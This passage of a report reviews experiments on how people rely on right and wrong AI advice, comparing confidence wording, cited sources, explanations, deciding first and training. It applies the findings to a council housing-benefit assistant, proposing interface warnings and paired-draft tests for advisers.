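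Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, especially in experts. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so either could have produced the gain. The 7.6 points also average the cases with right and wrong recommendations. Scores may have fallen when the recommendation was right, though by less than they rose when it was wrong.

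### Expressed uncertainty

A language model's internal probabilities often give some indication of whether its answer is right, but readers rarely benefit from it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

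Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People judged the answers more accurately when the analysis included only cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers simulated this match by selecting responses after the experiment, so no participant used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence.

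Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to answer, and learning that the model's answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. An operator who sees a warning therefore also needs a source to check or a colleague to ask.

Another experiment covered in Blanchard and colleagues' review did let people look things up. Its 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from an AI system that was right on four and wrong on four. Some of the system's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". When the system was wrong, people answered correctly 52% of the time if it had expressed this doubt and 44% if it had not. When it was right, the figures were 89% and 92%. First-person doubt therefore made people modestly better at telling the system's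 right answers from its wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" raised accuracy by 15 points when the system was wrong but lowered it by 12 when it was right, which is closer to general distrust.

People who worked without the AI did at least as well as any other group, getting 74% of answers correct. The group whose system expressed first-person doubt got 73%, and the group whose system never expressed doubt got 64%. A deployer whose system is wrong half the time would do better to switch it off than to change how it expresses doubt.

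Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people did so 4% of the time when the answer opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's", though most English speakers would struggle to explain the difference between the last two.

Confidence percentages can be just as ambiguous. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about them. Some thought 85% was the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and sources had small effects on how accurate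 and trustworthy an answer seemed. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured only impressions, so it cannot show whether anyone would have acted differently.

### Visible sources

Sources have some of the clearest evidence of improved discrimination. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither:

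| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people agree less with wrong answers and, if anything, more with right ones. Explanations made them agree more with both. Adding a fluent explanation to a wrong answer with sources removed most of the sources' benefit, and people accepted the answer almost as often as when it had neither.

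People opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that cited any. All the sources were real and relevant, which is not true of every AI tool. A link to a real court decision could make a lawyer more confident in a false statement, even if the decision does not support it.

The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several forms in radiology. Physicians did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

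### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people liked them less, and the benefit went mostly to those who enjoy demanding mental work.

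Deciding first is not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. The online participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* all decided first, but with plain advice they still switched to a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer. The medical students also decided first, and they changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time. The students had studied the subject, while the online participants found their questions very hard, which may explain much of the difference. Requiring operators to decide first probably helps most when they know enough to form a well-founded view.

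Deciding before seeing the system's output also takes time on every case, including the great majority where the output is right. A benefits office could reasonably ask advisers to decide whether somebody qualifies before they open a draft refusal, but not before they open a reply about office hours.

### Training and planted errors

General training on AI does not eliminate automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked on six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% chose to. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced automation bias, only that a good deal remained.

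Training can backfire if it teaches people how to use a tool but not when to doubt it. In a 2023 experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after training in writing prompts.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found much less automation bias among those with more radiology training. The study included only about 20 residents, and their level of training was not randomly assigned.

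None of these trials compared a course built on real failures with an ordinary one. The best support for such a course is indirect and comes from Cabrera's descriptions of where an AI fails. Other organisations could copy the format described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then practised diagnosis with a chatbot.

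Planted errors have a better-tested precedent in the luggage experiments. Wolfe and colleagues later found that when tools became rare, people became quicker to decide that nothing was there, but no worse at recognising the tools. Several remedies failed, but short practice sessions in which tools were common, with feedback on every answer, kept people alert during the long stretches that followed. By the same reasoning, planted errors would mainly make operators more willing to reject a draft, so they might reject more correct drafts too. Operators also need to learn afterwards which drafts were faulty, since the sessions that worked included feedback.

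### From the laboratory to daily work

In most of these experiments about half of the advice was wrong, and a warning that raises scores under those conditions can lower them when errors are rarer. Suppose a warning raises scores by 20 points when the advice is wrong and lowers them by 5 when it is right. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the average rises by 7.5 points, about as much as Qazi and colleagues found. If only 4% of the advice is wrong, as with the councils' housing-benefit assistant, the average falls by 4 points (0.04 × 20 − 0.96 × 5). The warning may still be worthwhile if a wrong reply does far more harm than an unnecessary check, but a deployer has to work that out from its own error rate.

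Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, and they have no queue of patients or claimants. MedPath's entry for a trial of ChatGPT and physicians lists time pressure and fatigue among the suspected causes of automation bias, but direct tests are scarce. In 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without time pressure. In 7% of cases, experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This was one small experiment, and it does not settle how operators respond to wrong advice at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

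Some differences help the operator. A benefits adviser knows the rules far better than an online participant knows the answer to a trivia question, and can ask a colleague. An adviser who uses one system for months can also learn where it tends to make mistakes, provided somebody tells them which replies were wrong.

### What belongs in the interface and what in training

The evidence favours putting a limitation in the interface whenever software can recognise the risky output, because the warning can then appear when it is needed and stay away when it isn't. If only a person can recognise the risk, the operator needs training. If neither can, a warning is useless and the case should go elsewhere. For the four entries in the council's register, that gives:

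| Limitation | Where it belongs | What the adviser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated rules on savings | Interface | The list of exceptions, with a link to the rule, beside any draft that mentions savings |
| Out-of-date law | Interface | A warning only if the rule has changed since the date of the source |
| No tests for care leavers | Interface and training | A question about time in care before the draft opens, and training on why it matters |
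| Worse replies in Somali | Neither | Nothing, because the software sends the enquiry to an interpreter |

Training can then focus on what is hard to convey on a screen, such as what a plausible but incomplete reply looks like. The council has 18 real examples from its test of drafts about savings. Advisers could review some of them mixed with correct drafts, try to find the faults, and then see the answers.

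False alarms limit how many warnings the interface can usefully show. When a problem is rare, most warnings about it can be false, as in the Rite Aid example. If a warning appears on 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones, and 4% of drafts are wrong, only one warning in four is justified, and advisers will soon learn to click past the warnings.

### Testing whether operators know

The councils' earlier check added only faulty drafts to advisers' work, so an adviser who distrusts every draft would pass the check. A better test uses pairs of drafts that differ in one respect. For example, two replies could explain the savings limit in the same words, but only one would mention that compensation for an injury does not count. An adviser who knows the limitation will correct the incomplete reply and approve the complete one. An adviser who rejects both is merely suspicious of drafts in general,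 and one who approves both either doesn't know the limitation or isn't applying it.

The councils could test a new warning in the same way. They could split 40 advisers at random into two groups of 20, show the warning to one group, and add five faulty and five correct drafts to each adviser's work over a month. No adviser should see both drafts in a pair close together. Each group would review 100 faulty drafts, roughly enough to detect a rise in the share rejected from 40% to 60%, but not a much smaller rise. Advisers should know that tests take place, though not when, and the software must stop every planted draft before it reaches a resident.

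The councils should repeat the test after a few months, when the warning is no longer new. If advisers are by then rejecting correct drafts as readily as faulty ones, showing the warning more often will not help. The councils should instead rewrite it to name the fault advisers should look for.
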